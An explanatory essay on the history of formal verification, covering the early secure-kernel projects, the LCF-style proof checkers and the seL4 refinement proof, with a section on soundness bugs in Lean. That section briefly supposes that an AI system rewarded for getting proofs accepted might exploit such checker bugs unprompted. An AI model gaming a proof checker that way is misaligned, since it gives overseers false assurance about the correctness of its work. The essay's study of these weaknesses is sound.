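# Verified kernels, compilers and drone software: seL4, CompCert and DARPA HACMS, and what they suggest about verified AI safety

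## What did the first verified-system projects attempt, and where did they stop?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or its design satisfies a precisely stated property. Unlike testing, which checks a program on only some inputs, a proof can cover every possible input. Computer scientists have worked toward verifying operating systems since the early 1970s, mostly with American military money, and in 1983 the United States Department of Defense made formal verification a condition of its highest rating for secure computers. Few systems earned that rating, and it required proofs only about the design, not about the code that the machine ran. Proofs about the code of realistic software arrived between about 2005 and 2017, with seL4, a small operating-system kernel; CompCert, a compiler; and HACMS, a programme on drones and other vehicles at the Pentagon's research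 agency, DARPA.

### The kernel and what one has to trust

An operating system shares out a computer's memory, processor time and devices among programs. Its kernel is the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where nothing restricts its access to the hardware. Suppose the kernel contains a function, read_file, that gives a user the contents of a file and must never return another user's file. Even if those few lines are correct, a fault in an unrelated part of the kernel might let a program overwrite the table of file owners or read the file's bytes straight out of memory. A kernel fault can also defeat password checks and encryption in ordinary programs, because those programs run on top of the kernel and have no defence against it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out in *seL4*, the paper that announced the proof of that kernel, that any fault in a kernel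 can undermine the correct operation of the whole system. Gernot Heiser (2026), a co-author of that paper, notes that mainstream operating systems run to tens of millions of lines, and a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. By that rule, ten million lines would hold at least ten thousand bugs.

The trusted computing base is every part of a system that must be correct for its security claim to hold. For read_file, it includes the function itself, the table of owners, the code that logs users in, the rest of the kernel, the compiler that turned the source code into machine instructions, and the processor. A word processor is outside it, because even a word processor full of bugs can't show one user another user's file.

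That distinction suggested a way to build secure systems. In the early 1970s the military hired "tiger teams" to break into its own computers. The teams always succeeded, according to Ford Aerospace's *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS)* (1981), the final report of one of the projects described below. Patching did not work because there were too many places where a small mistake could create a vulnerability. Researchers therefore proposed to put everything critical to security into one small "security kernel", which would check every access, be protected from tampering, and be small enough to analyse completely. Tom Perrine explains in a 2002 retrospective on KSOS that this approach was attractive because bugs in the rest of the operating system could not compromise security.

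### Specification and proof

To prove anything about read_file, someone must first write down what it is supposed to do. A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a system must do or must never do. Here is a design for the function, for a user u who asks for a file f:

```
read_file(u, f):
    if owner(f) = u then return contents(f)
    else return "refused"
```

One specification is that, for all users u and all files f and g, if read_file(u, f) returns the contents of g, then owner(g) = u.

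The proof has two cases. If owner(f) = u, the function returns the contents of f, so g is f and its owner is u. Otherwise, the function returns no file and there is nothing to check. The proof covers every user and every file, including ones that do not exist yet, which testing could not do. In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so a machine can check the proof.

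The proof rules out only some failures. A function that refused everybody would satisfy the same specification. So would one that answered "refused" for other people's files and "no such file" for missing ones, though a snoop could use the difference to find out which files exist. The proof also covers only the three-line design above. Real code might copy each file into a buffer, a reusable patch of memory, and on a refusal leave the previous user's file there for the next caller to read. The design has no buffer, so the proof cannot rule this out.

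Military users needed a rule more elaborate than ownership. The model that most projects adopted came from researchers at the MITRE Corporation, Bell and LaPadula, in the mid-1970s. It gives every file and every running program a security level, made up of a classification (Unclassified up to Top Secret) and a set of need-to-know categories. Level A ≤ level B when A's classification is no higher than B's and A's categories are a subset of B's. Two rules follow:

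- A program at level B may read a file at level A only if A ≤ B.
- A program at level B may write to a file at level A only if B ≤ A.

The reading rule follows how people already handled paper documents. The writing rule is meant to stop a program with Secret access, perhaps one an enemy has tampered with, from copying a Secret file into an Unclassified one.

The proof that a system obeys these rules relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the system starts in a secure state and no operation can take it from a secure state to an insecure one, it stays secure however long it runs.

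### What the Orange Book required

In August 1983 the Defense Department's Computer Security Center issued criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The Department reissued them as a formal standard in December 1985. Systems in the top class, A1, had the same features as those in the class below, but their developers had to supply more evidence that they were secure. The developer had to write a formal model of the security policy, prove the model consistent with its own axioms, write a formal top-level specification of the trusted computing base, and show that the specification agreed with the model, using formal methods where tools existed and informal argument where they did not. The developer could then argue informally that the code matched the specification. For read_file, this would mean proving that the three-line design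 never releases another user's file, then arguing piece by piece that the real code matched the design. The Orange Book covered proofs about source code only in a closing section on systems "beyond A1", and the Center considered most of the improvements in that section out of reach of current technology.

*Analysis of a kernel verification* describes Honeywell's SCOMP as the first system evaluated against these requirements and the first commercially available formally verified operating system. "Verified" here means verified in the A1 sense. People disagree about why there were so few A1 systems.

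The Center had reason to be cautious about code. Three projects of the 1970s had already tried to get further.

### UCLA Secure Unix

With DARPA's support, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles built a secure version of the Unix operating system around a small kernel. *Specification and Verification of the UCLA Unix Security Kernel* (Walker, Kemmerer and Popek, 1980) describes the work. From the outset, the group aimed to prove the functional correctness of the code, meaning that the program behaves exactly as its specification allows for every input. It tried to do this by refinement, which means showing that every behaviour of the detailed system is also a behaviour that the abstract one allows. For read_file, that would mean proving that the real function, including its buffer, can do nothing that the three-line version could not. Anything proved about what callers can observe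 of the three-line version would then hold for the code too.

The group finished about 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years, according to Klein and colleagues, who took the same route three decades later. Most of the effort went into invariants. For example, a proof about read_file relies on the table of owners being intact, so somebody has to show that every other operation in the kernel keeps it intact.

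Proof tools of the time handled pointers poorly, and kernel code uses these memory addresses everywhere. The simplifications that made the proofs feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower, so few people would have wanted to run it even if the proof had been complete.

### PSOS

The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) project began in 1973 at SRI, a research institute in California, and had wider aims than UCLA's. *A Provably Secure Operating System* (Neumann, Robinson and colleagues, 1975) set out a method meant to cover design, implementation and proof together. The design used capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that identify an object and list what the holder may do with that object. In such a system, read_file would not look up a file's owner, because a user without a capability for the file could not ask for it.

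The designers arranged PSOS in 17 layers, with capabilities at the bottom and the interpreter for users' requests at the top. They used their own formal language, SPECIAL, to specify each layer's modules and how its objects would be built from those in lower layers. They expected the bottom seven layers to be implemented in hardware.

The name Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) implied that the system could be proved secure, but the project proved much less. *PSOS Revisited* (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003) reports some simple illustrative proofs and says it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system.

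Neumann and Feiertag's retrospective is most useful on the difference between a design proof and an implementation proof. The design proof that nobody can forge a capability rests almost entirely on two facts. Only two machine instructions create capabilities: one makes a new capability with a fresh identifier and full rights, and the other copies an existing capability with the same rights or fewer. Every genuine capability is also marked by a hidden tag bit that software cannot access. An implementation proof would have to show that the actual circuits behave this way. The difference is starker for the leftover data in the read_file buffer. SPECIAL had no way to refer to data left behind in memory, so a design proof that no such data exists is "almost trivial". For the code, the same claim means something only after someone has proved that the code matches the specification.

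### KSOS

The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was the attempt to turn this research into a product. Ford Aerospace worked on it from 1977 as a secure replacement for Unix on the PDP-11/70, a common minicomputer, with SRI as the subcontractor for verification. The engineers borrowed the PSOS method and the SPECIAL language, and they specified all 34 calls that a program could make to the kernel.

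They then checked those specifications with an SRI tool. Wherever information moved from one place to another, the tool wrote a formula stating that the source's level was ≤ the destination's level. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, tried to prove each formula. If every formula was true, the design obeyed the Bell–LaPadula rules. In one example that Ford Aerospace published, a kernel operation copied information from a running program into a new segment of memory. The prover failed because the specification didn't state that the new segment's level must be at least as high as the program's. Adding that condition would repair the specification.

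The first full run, in November 1979, generated 1,654 formulas and left 313 unproved. For the final run, in February 1980, the text of the report gives 315 of 1,598 formulas as unproved, but its call-by-call table, dated a week later, lists 138. Some of the unproved formulas were true but beyond the prover, so these figures are not counts of security holes. Others showed that two programs could signal to each other by using up a shared resource. The engineers could slow this signaling with random delays but could not eliminate it. The analysts found no blatant violation, but they did find faults that the contractor, the subcontractor and the customer had all missed through several rounds of reading. One fault, similar to the "no such file" problem, let a program learn from an error code whether another program existed at a higher security level.

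The design proofs were therefore useful, but they had gaps and errors. The engineers gave the prover extra axioms, which it accepted without proof, and for several runs one of these was wrong. It stated in effect that programs could reach only objects at their own level, and the prover used it to prove several formulas that it should not have. The project also ran out of money before anyone could run the tools on the final specifications. Programs with permission to break the rules, which some routine administration requires, went largely unproved because the Bell–LaPadula model had no direct way to describe such permissions.

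The KSOS project proved almost nothing about its code. Its one code proof covered the procedure that compares two security levels, and only after the engineers had removed nearly all of the procedure's data structures. Ford Aerospace calls it "very much a toy example". The report attributes this to the budget in one place and to technical problems in others. SRI's tool for translating code in Modula, the kernel's programming language, into formulas still did not work when the contract ended. Ford Aerospace estimated that code proofs were at least ten times as hard as design proofs. The lower-level specifications, which were meant to link the design to the code, had been written after the code, by transcribing it into SPECIAL.

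Late in the project, the engineers spent about two person-days comparing one module's specification with its code by hand, to get a rough idea of what a proof would involve. The first operation went smoothly. The next one stored data in memory, which the specification represented as a list of integers. Nothing in the code corresponded to that list; there were only signals passing through the machine's input and output channels. To continue, the engineers would have had to describe part of the computer's hardware in logic, and it was too late for that. read_file has the same difficulty because "contents(f)" is a single value in the design but a stream of bytes arriving from a disk on a real machine.

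The KSOS source code became public again in 2026. Perrine recovered a copy of the development tree in March, and the keeper of the Unix Heritage Society's archive agreed in April to take it, according to goyo's *README file to accompany the KSOS distribution*.

### From design to running code

An informal argument that code matches a design relies on people noticing every difference. On KSOS, a single kernel call might have as many as seven descriptions, which staff had to keep consistent by hand. The project lacked three things that a proof would need: an exact mathematical meaning for the programming language, a specification close enough to the code to compare with it line by line, and a prover that could handle the result. The first completed proof of a kernel's implementation appeared in 1989, for an idealised 320-line kernel called KIT. The first for a general-purpose kernel, seL4,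 came twenty years later.

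## How can anyone trust a proof too long to read?

A proof about all the code in a real operating-system kernel is far too long for anyone to read. The 2009 seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long. Thirty years earlier, three computer scientists had argued that nobody would ever have good reason to believe such a proof.

### The objection

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Somebody sketches a proof on a blackboard and colleagues look for holes in it. If it survives, referees read it, and other mathematicians then restate it, generalise it and build on it. This process tends to expose mistakes, though sometimes slowly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. It stood for eleven years before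 Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In a case from the paper's own era, an American and a Japanese group of topologists proved contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. The Japanese group gave way only when a third group's proof agreed with the American one.

De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would read proofs about programs or borrow ideas from them, because such proofs are long and shallow, with page after page of substitutions and simple algebra. People could therefore believe them only "as a pure act of faith". They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Even if the message were right, the programmer would not know how the program behaves outside the conditions the proof assumed.

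Some of their arguments don't depend on whether people can read a proof, and these still hold. Someone has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof can show that they got it right. Real programs also change constantly, and a proof of one version may be little help with the next. The argument about reading is weaker because it relies on the assumption that confidence in a long proof must come from people going through its steps.

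"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) considered leaving the work to a machine but dismissed the idea as hopeless. It cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide the truth of every formula up to a thousand bits long, even in a simple theory, would have to fill the observable universe. But that limit applies to finding proofs. Checking an existing proof takes only a small mechanical test for each step, and a program that does nothing else can be short enough for people to read. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* that year, later complained that it had compared sensible engineering with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

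### Theorems that a program cannot forge

By the time the paper appeared, Robin Milner's group in Edinburgh already had a system that separated finding a proof from checking it. Milner had written a proof-checking program called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) at Stanford in 1972. He designed a new programming language, ML, for its successor, Edinburgh LCF, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. ML let him make "theorem" a protected data type. Any program can hold, copy or pass around a theorem, but only a short list of functions can create one. PSOS protected its capabilities in much the same way.

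Each of those functions carries out one rule of logic. Write Γ ⊢ A for "A follows from the assumptions Γ", and ∧ for "and". Four rules are enough for a small example:

```
assume(A)              gives   A ⊢ A
left(Γ ⊢ A ∧ B)        gives   Γ ⊢ A
right(Γ ⊢ A ∧ B)       gives   Γ ⊢ B
both(Γ ⊢ A, Δ ⊢ B)     gives   Γ, Δ ⊢ A ∧ B
```

To derive "B and A" from "A and B", a program calls them in this order:

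```
1.  assume(A ∧ B)      A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B
2.  right(line 1)      A ∧ B ⊢ B
3.  left(line 1)       A ∧ B ⊢ A
4.  both(line 2, 3)    A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A
```

Suppose the programmer makes a mistake. If they swap the two inputs in line 4, they get A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B, which is true but useless. If they apply "left" to line 2, the function stops with an error, because B is not an "and" statement. If they try to write ⊢ False directly, ML rejects the program before it runs, because only the code for the rules can access the inside of the theorem type.

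The code that implements the rules is called the logical kernel. It is different from an operating-system kernel, though both are small and everything else depends on them. As with secure operating systems, the argument for trusting it rests on an invariant, which here is that every theorem in the machine's memory is true. The invariant holds because every rule turns true theorems into true theorems, and there is no other way to make one. The program therefore doesn't need to record how it reached a result. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) credit Milner's protected types with making the system sound and with removing the need to store proofs, which mattered on the small computers of the 1970s.

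### Tactics

Nobody would get through 200,000 lines by calling rules one at a time. Users write programs called tactics, which start from the statement they want and work backwards. Here is a simple one for statements built with "and". It first applies "left" and "right" to the assumption as often as it can and keeps every theorem that results. Then it runs this:

```
prove(goal):
    if a kept theorem has the conclusion goal, return that theorem
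    if goal has the form X ∧ Y, return both(prove(X), prove(Y))
    otherwise fail
```

For the assumption A ∧ B, the tactic keeps theorems for A ∧ B, A and B. The goal B ∧ A is not among them, so it splits the goal into B and A, finds both, and joins them. That produces the same four-line proof without anyone writing it out. The same few lines of code would rearrange an assumption with five hundred parts.

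A badly written tactic may search in the wrong place for an hour, but it can't produce a false theorem, because it has to call the kernel's functions to produce any theorem. The LCF approach therefore lets users add their own code without putting correctness at risk, as Paulson notes in *Computational Logic* (2017). It also takes less computation than one might expect, because an automatic procedure may try a million steps that lead nowhere, and only the short successful path has to go through the kernel.

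The kernel cannot detect a false axiom, like the one the KSOS engineers gave their prover. Users of later systems mostly avoid axioms and instead introduce new concepts through definitions, which the system checks before accepting.

### The descendants of LCF

Lawrence Paulson had rebuilt the system as Cambridge LCF by 1985. Paulson (2022) recalls in *Memories* that nobody cared about it because the branch of logic it served had gone out of fashion. But Mike Gordon adapted the code for verifying hardware, which led in 1988 to HOL, named after higher-order logic. HOL4 and HOL Light belong to the same family. Paulson started Isabelle in 1986 as a framework for many different logics. Isabelle/HOL, the version for higher-order logic that the seL4 team used, followed in 1993. In all of these systems, which descend directly from LCF, a theorem is still a protected value that only the kernel can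 make.

Rocq, whose name was Coq until 2025, has a looser connection. Gérard Huet used the Cambridge LCF code for the early experiments that led to it, and Rocq has tactics, but its kernel does a different job. In Rocq a proof is itself a small program, and the statement it proves is that program's type. The proof that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A is a function that takes a pair and returns it the other way round:

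```
fun h => (right h, left h)
```

Tactics build such a function, and the kernel then checks that it has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. Some writers still count Rocq as an LCF system because everything has to pass through the kernel. Unlike a traditional LCF system, though, Rocq keeps the whole proof, so a separate program can check it again later. Xavier Leroy's team wrote the CompCert compiler's proof in Rocq.

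Lean is the newest of the group. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current version, Lean 4, came out officially in 2023, according to Broekhoff (2025). Its logic resembles Rocq's, and it stores proofs the same way. Like Milner's LCF, it separates tactics, which anyone may write, from a small checker, though it took none of its code from LCF. De Moura tells audiences that they need to trust only that checker.

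### What changed between 1985 and 2005

Milner's design made long proofs trustworthy, but they were still very laborious to write. Isabelle gained tools to make this easier gradually. Tobias Nipkow added an engine for automatic simplification in 1989. Support for ordinary parts of programming came later, with recursive functions and records in 1998 and full support for data types such as lists and trees in 1999. An operating-system kernel's state is naturally a record with many fields, and before 1998 anyone who wanted to reason about such a record in Isabelle had to build the support for records first. Libraries of proved theorems grew at the same time, so people no longer had to start by proving basic facts about numbers and sets.

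Proofs also became easier to read. An old-style proof was a list of tactic names, which meant nothing to anyone who was not running it. In 1999 Makarius Wenzel gave Isabelle a structured language, Isar, in which the author writes down the intermediate claims:

```
lemma
  assumes "A ∧ B"
  shows "B ∧ A"
proof
  show "B" using assms by simp
  show "A" using assms by simp
qed
```

This partly answers De Millo and colleagues on their own terms, because a person can follow the outline of such a proof and let the machine check the details.

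Automation took over more of those details. Decision procedures are programs guaranteed to settle every question of a certain kind, such as whether one set of inequalities between whole numbers implies another. Proofs about memory addresses are full of such questions. In the early 2000s Paulson's group also began connecting Isabelle to outside automatic provers, through a tool called Sledgehammer. It picks out a few hundred library theorems that might be relevant and sends them to the provers along with the statement to be proved. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer takes only the list of theorems that prover used, and Isabelle rebuilds the proof through its own kernel. A bug in an outside prover therefore can't get a false theorem into Isabelle, though it can waste the user's time. Meanwhile, the memory of an ordinary research computer grew from a few megabytes to a gigabyte or more.

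The four-colour theorem shows how far the tools had come by 2005. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof in Rocq, using a later version of the argument with 633 cases. Gonthier wrote the case-checking program inside Rocq and proved it correct too, so nobody had to trust a separate program. The proof took around 60,000 lines, a little under a third the length of the seL4 proof four years later.

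In 2008 the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that it still usually took a week to turn one printed page of textbook mathematics into machine-checked form.

De Millo and colleagues had also predicted that no community could form around program proofs, because nobody would have a reason to look at anyone else's. For formal proofs in general, that has turned out wrong. According to a June 2026 talk for Lean, its mathematical library has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, who build on one another's results. The talk also quoted Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician with access to as good a community of human readers as anyone. In 2020 he asked for a formal check of one of his theorems because he still had "some small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean and found only minor things to correct.

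### Bugs in the checkers

A logical kernel is software, so it can have bugs. HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq have each accepted a proof of something false.

In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published an inconsistency they had found in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but it did not look for circles that ran through both the definition of a constant and the definition of a type. A user could therefore declare a truth value c, define a type T whose members are True and c, and then define c to mean "T has more than one member". If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. From that contradiction, a user could prove any statement in Isabelle. In a mailing-list argument over how serious this was, Kubota quoted Nipkow's view that it "endangers the very core of what we are doing". The developers later extended the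 check to cover both kinds of definition together.

In the summer of 2026, people began using AI models to look for flaws in Lean. On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 reported a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which already made cruder attacks possible.

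The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. The kernel had skipped part of its checking for some nested data types, which are types such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report, according to the post-mortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be cheating.

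Kumar's file also got past nanoda, a separate Lean proof checker written by different people in a different programming language. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar's proof exploited both bugs at once, according to Lean's notes (2026) for the repaired version. Two independent checkers are very unlikely to both err on a proof written in good faith, but they offer much less protection against someone who is looking for a bug in each.

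In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. The first involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test sometimes misses an equality, which is harmless, but to save time the kernel also combined earlier results, concluding that a equals c if it had found that a equals b and b equals c. Its result could therefore depend on which comparisons it had already made, and a carefully built input exploited that. Nanoda caught this bug but missed the second, a mistake in the test for whether an expression is a proposition, because its own code contained the same mistake. The third overflowed a counter in the software underneath the kernel and needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean's notes (2026) for the August release add that some older versions of an outside arithmetic library could also lead Lean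 to wrong results.

Lean can accept a false proof even without a bug in its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security firm traced the problem to a function that extracts pieces of text, whose mathematical definition in Lean did not match the code that ran. Lean allows a proof to run a calculation as compiled code for speed, but anyone who uses this option has to trust the compiled code as well as the kernel.

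The three bugs that Selsam reported all needed deliberately constructed input, and according to Lean's September notes (2026), they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people checking their own work. That should reassure a team like seL4's, which had no wish to fool its own tools. It is less comforting when an AI system writes the proof, since a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find such a bug without anyone asking it to. The Collatz case also got attention partly because the result was so surprising that nobody believed it, so people went looking for the bug. A false lemma about memory management, deep inside a long proof, would not have raised the same suspicion.

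### Checking the checkers

The bugs have revived an old argument about how much belongs in a kernel. In Isabelle and HOL, ordinary code outside the kernel builds data types such as trees from more basic definitions, so a mistake in that code normally produces an error message. Lean's kernel handles such types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post written the same week, draws lessons from the episode without gloating, since Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and may have more.

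Lean's developers have promised more testing and more independent kernels. A public website already compares several kernels, because a proof that one accepts and another rejects points to a bug in one of them. As the proposition bug showed, this comparison works best when the kernels do not share the same mistake.

A stronger remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. Milawa, an early example, has a logical kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) explains how a chain of proofs connects the rules of Milawa's logic to that kernel, then to a verified version of Lisp, and finally to some 7,000 machine instructions. Candle, which Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, does the same for HOL Light. They wrote it in CakeML, a relative of ML with a verified compiler, and proved that every theorem the running machine code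 produces follows in higher-order logic, whatever tactics the user loads. The proof covers faults in the compiler, the runtime and the kernel's logic, but not in the processor. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a kernel for Lean written in Lean itself, partly so that Lean can be used to prove things about it. Lean's developers believe that this kernel did not have the proposition bug that the official kernel and nanoda shared.

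The proof about Candle also needed a checker, which was HOL4. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so a proof like Candle's has to assume a somewhat stronger theory than the one it is about. But a faulty proof could let a false theorem through Candle only if HOL4 had accepted a false statement about Candle's code and that code contained a matching bug.

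## What did the seL4 team prove about their microkernel, and how?

On 29 July 2009, a Sydney team from NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales finished a proof, checked by Isabelle, that seL4's roughly 7,500 lines of C code do only what a formal specification allows. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" that day, the marker Isabelle uses for a statement that nobody has proved yet. Like the UCLA group thirty years earlier, the team set out to prove functional correctness by refinement.

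### What the kernel does

seL4 leaves most of an operating system to ordinary programs. It has no files, so read_file would belong to a separate program, a file server, and even the disk driver would run outside the kernel. The kernel divides the processor's time among threads, which are sequences of instructions that run independently. It gives each program an address space, which is the range of memory that the program can use. It also carries messages between programs.

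Capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that PSOS also used, control all of this. seL4 prevents forgery by keeping them in kernel memory, which programs cannot write to, so it needs no hidden tag bit in the hardware.

Suppose a mail program needs to read a file. It must have a capability to send messages to the file server, and without one it can't contact the server at all. When the program makes a request, the kernel checks for the capability and delivers the request with a badge, a number attached to the capability that the sender cannot change. The file server uses the badge to identify the sender, which it compares with the file's owner. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which programs could make only six kinds of call to the kernel. Five required a capability, and the sixth just gave up the processor.

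### A kernel designed for proof

Operating system developers usually start from the hardware and care about speed, while people who write proofs prefer to start from a simple model. The seL4 team needed to combine the two approaches, so its developers first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to ordinary mathematics. They ran real compiled programs on the prototype, using simulated hardware, and changed the design when something didn't work.

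A tool then translated the Haskell into Isabelle, producing an executable specification that describes how the kernel works, including its data structures. Separately, the proof engineers wrote an abstract specification by hand, which describes what each call does but not how. Finally, the developers rewrote the kernel by hand in C. They could not use the Haskell version because Haskell programs need supporting code that is much bigger than the kernel and that nobody had verified. The Haskell prototype is not part of the finished proof, so a mistake in translating it could not make the proof wrong.

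The team also simplified the kernel to make the proof easier. The most important simplification concerned interrupts, which are signals from devices that make the processor pause its current work. If an interrupt could arrive at any moment, the proof would have to consider what might happen between any two lines of kernel code. seL4 therefore keeps interrupts off for most of the time that the kernel is running. Only a few long operations, such as deleting an object, check at chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the kernel leaves its data in a consistent state, handles the interrupt and then restarts the call, repeating all its checks. The proof also covers only one processor core, because proofs about code running on several cores at once are much harder.

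Most kernels decide when to allocate memory for a new thread or table, but seL4 leaves this to user programs. It gives them free memory as "untyped" capabilities, and a program that wants a new thread must supply untyped memory of its own. The proof then has to show that new objects fit inside the supplied memory and don't overlap, but not that memory is shared out sensibly. Sharing it out sensibly still matters, so the user program that does this may have to be verified separately.

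Two smaller concessions saved a lot of work. Most kernel calls first check that the request is valid, without changing anything, and then carry it out in a phase that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo a partly completed request. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including pointers to local variables and jumps with "goto".

Unlike UCLA's, these choices did not make the kernel slow. In 2009 Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a one-way message, against 206 for a hand-written assembly version in OKL4, another kernel from the same family. The 224-cycle figure came from an optimised "fast path" that the 2009 proof did not cover. One engineer later verified it in about five months.

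### Refinement, one step at a time

A refinement proof has to cover everything the kernel might ever do, and nobody can check every behaviour separately, because a kernel may run for years. The team instead proved a condition about single steps, called forward simulation. It needs a relation that pairs each state of the concrete system, c, with states of the abstract system, a, that represent the same situation. The condition is:

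```
If   a and c are related, and c can step to c′,
then a can step to some a′ such that a′ and c′ are related.
```

If the two systems also start in related states, the abstract system can match every step the concrete one takes. Related states look the same to user programs, so programs see only behaviour that the specification allows. The condition requires the abstract system to match the concrete one, but not the reverse, because the specification may allow choices that the code never makes.

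The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, is a good example. Here is a simplified version at each level:

```
abstract:     current := any thread in Runnable
executable:   current := first thread in queue
C:            current = head;
```

Suppose that three threads are ready to run. The three levels might represent this as follows:

```
abstract:     Runnable = {T1, T2, T3}
executable:   queue = [T2, T1, T3]
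C:            head = 0x4000
              at 0x4000: T2's record, next = 0x7000
              at 0x7000: T1's record, next = 0x5000
              at 0x5000: T3's record, next = 0
```

An abstract state and an executable state are related if the queue contains exactly the threads in Runnable and both states have the same current thread. The executable scheduler picks T2. Because T2 is in the queue, it is also in Runnable, so the abstract scheduler could have picked it too. Neither the queue nor Runnable has changed, so the new states are still related.

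An executable state and a C state are related if following the pointers from "head" leads to the records of the queued threads in the right order and then to zero. The C code sets "current" to 0x4000, which the relation implies is the address of T2, the first thread in the queue. So the C step matches the executable step, which matches the abstract step.

Now suppose another kernel function puts T2 to sleep without removing it from the queue. T2 is no longer in Runnable, so if the scheduler picked it, the abstract version could not make the same choice. The team would find the mistake before getting to the scheduler, because the other function ends in a pair of states that are not related, so its proof would fail.

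The real scheduler keeps a list of threads for each priority. It searches the lists from the highest priority down and removes any thread it finds that cannot run. The real abstract specification is also looser than the one above, because it lets the scheduler choose the idle thread, which does nothing, even when other threads are ready. A kernel that always idled would therefore satisfy this part of the abstract specification, just as a read_file that refused everybody satisfied the specification in the first section. The executable specification rules this out by fixing the order of the search, and the team proved that the C code refines that specification too.

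The team proved two main theorems, that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Together they imply that the C code refines the abstract specification. The proofs also show that every call to the kernel eventually returns and that the C code never fails, so it never reads from an invalid address or breaks the rules of C as the team had formalised them. These results hold however user programs behave, because the proof assumes a user program may change any memory it can access in any way.

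### Invariants, and how to delete an object safely

The proof of the scheduler relies on the pointers in its list being intact, so every other function in the kernel has to leave them intact. A property that every function must preserve is called an invariant, and the team proved more than 150 of them. Many are simple to state, for example that objects in memory do not overlap, or that a pointer meant to lead to a thread's record does lead to one.

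The hardest invariants concern deletion. Suppose a program has used some untyped memory for a thread and now needs the same memory for something else. If a pointer to the old thread survives anywhere in the kernel, the kernel might later follow it and treat the new contents as a thread, which an attacker could exploit. Searching all of memory for leftover pointers would take too long, so seL4 instead checks a tree that records which capabilities came from which others. If the capability for the block of untyped memory has no children in this tree, the kernel reuses the block.

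To show that this test is enough, the team used three facts, given here in simplified form:

1. If an object holds a reference to another object, there is a capability to it somewhere.
2. A capability to any object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own capability.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x.

If the block's capability has no children, then there are no capabilities to any object in the block (fact 2). Those objects therefore hold no references (fact 1). Nothing refers to them either, since they would then hold references leading back (fact 3). Reusing the memory is therefore safe. The argument is short, but the team then had to show that every kernel operation preserves all three facts.

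As at UCLA, most of the work went into invariants. They took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement step, from the abstract specification to the executable one.

### What it cost and what it found

In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, more than twenty lines for every line of C. By 2014 the team was maintaining 480,000 lines, though this count includes specifications and several new proofs.

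Klein and colleagues broke down the work behind the 2009 result:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| The kernel: design, Haskell prototype, C code, documentation and testing | 2.2 |
| Tools, libraries and formal models of the languages | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |

These add up to about 22 person-years. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 for the whole project. On either figure, the proof took far more work than the kernel, but nearly half of the proof work went into tools that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that it could build and verify another kernel in about eight person-years.

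The team also argued that this cost would compare well with that of conventional security certification, but its two published estimates of the certification cost differ by a factor of ten. The 2009 paper used a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. The statistics page uses $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million.

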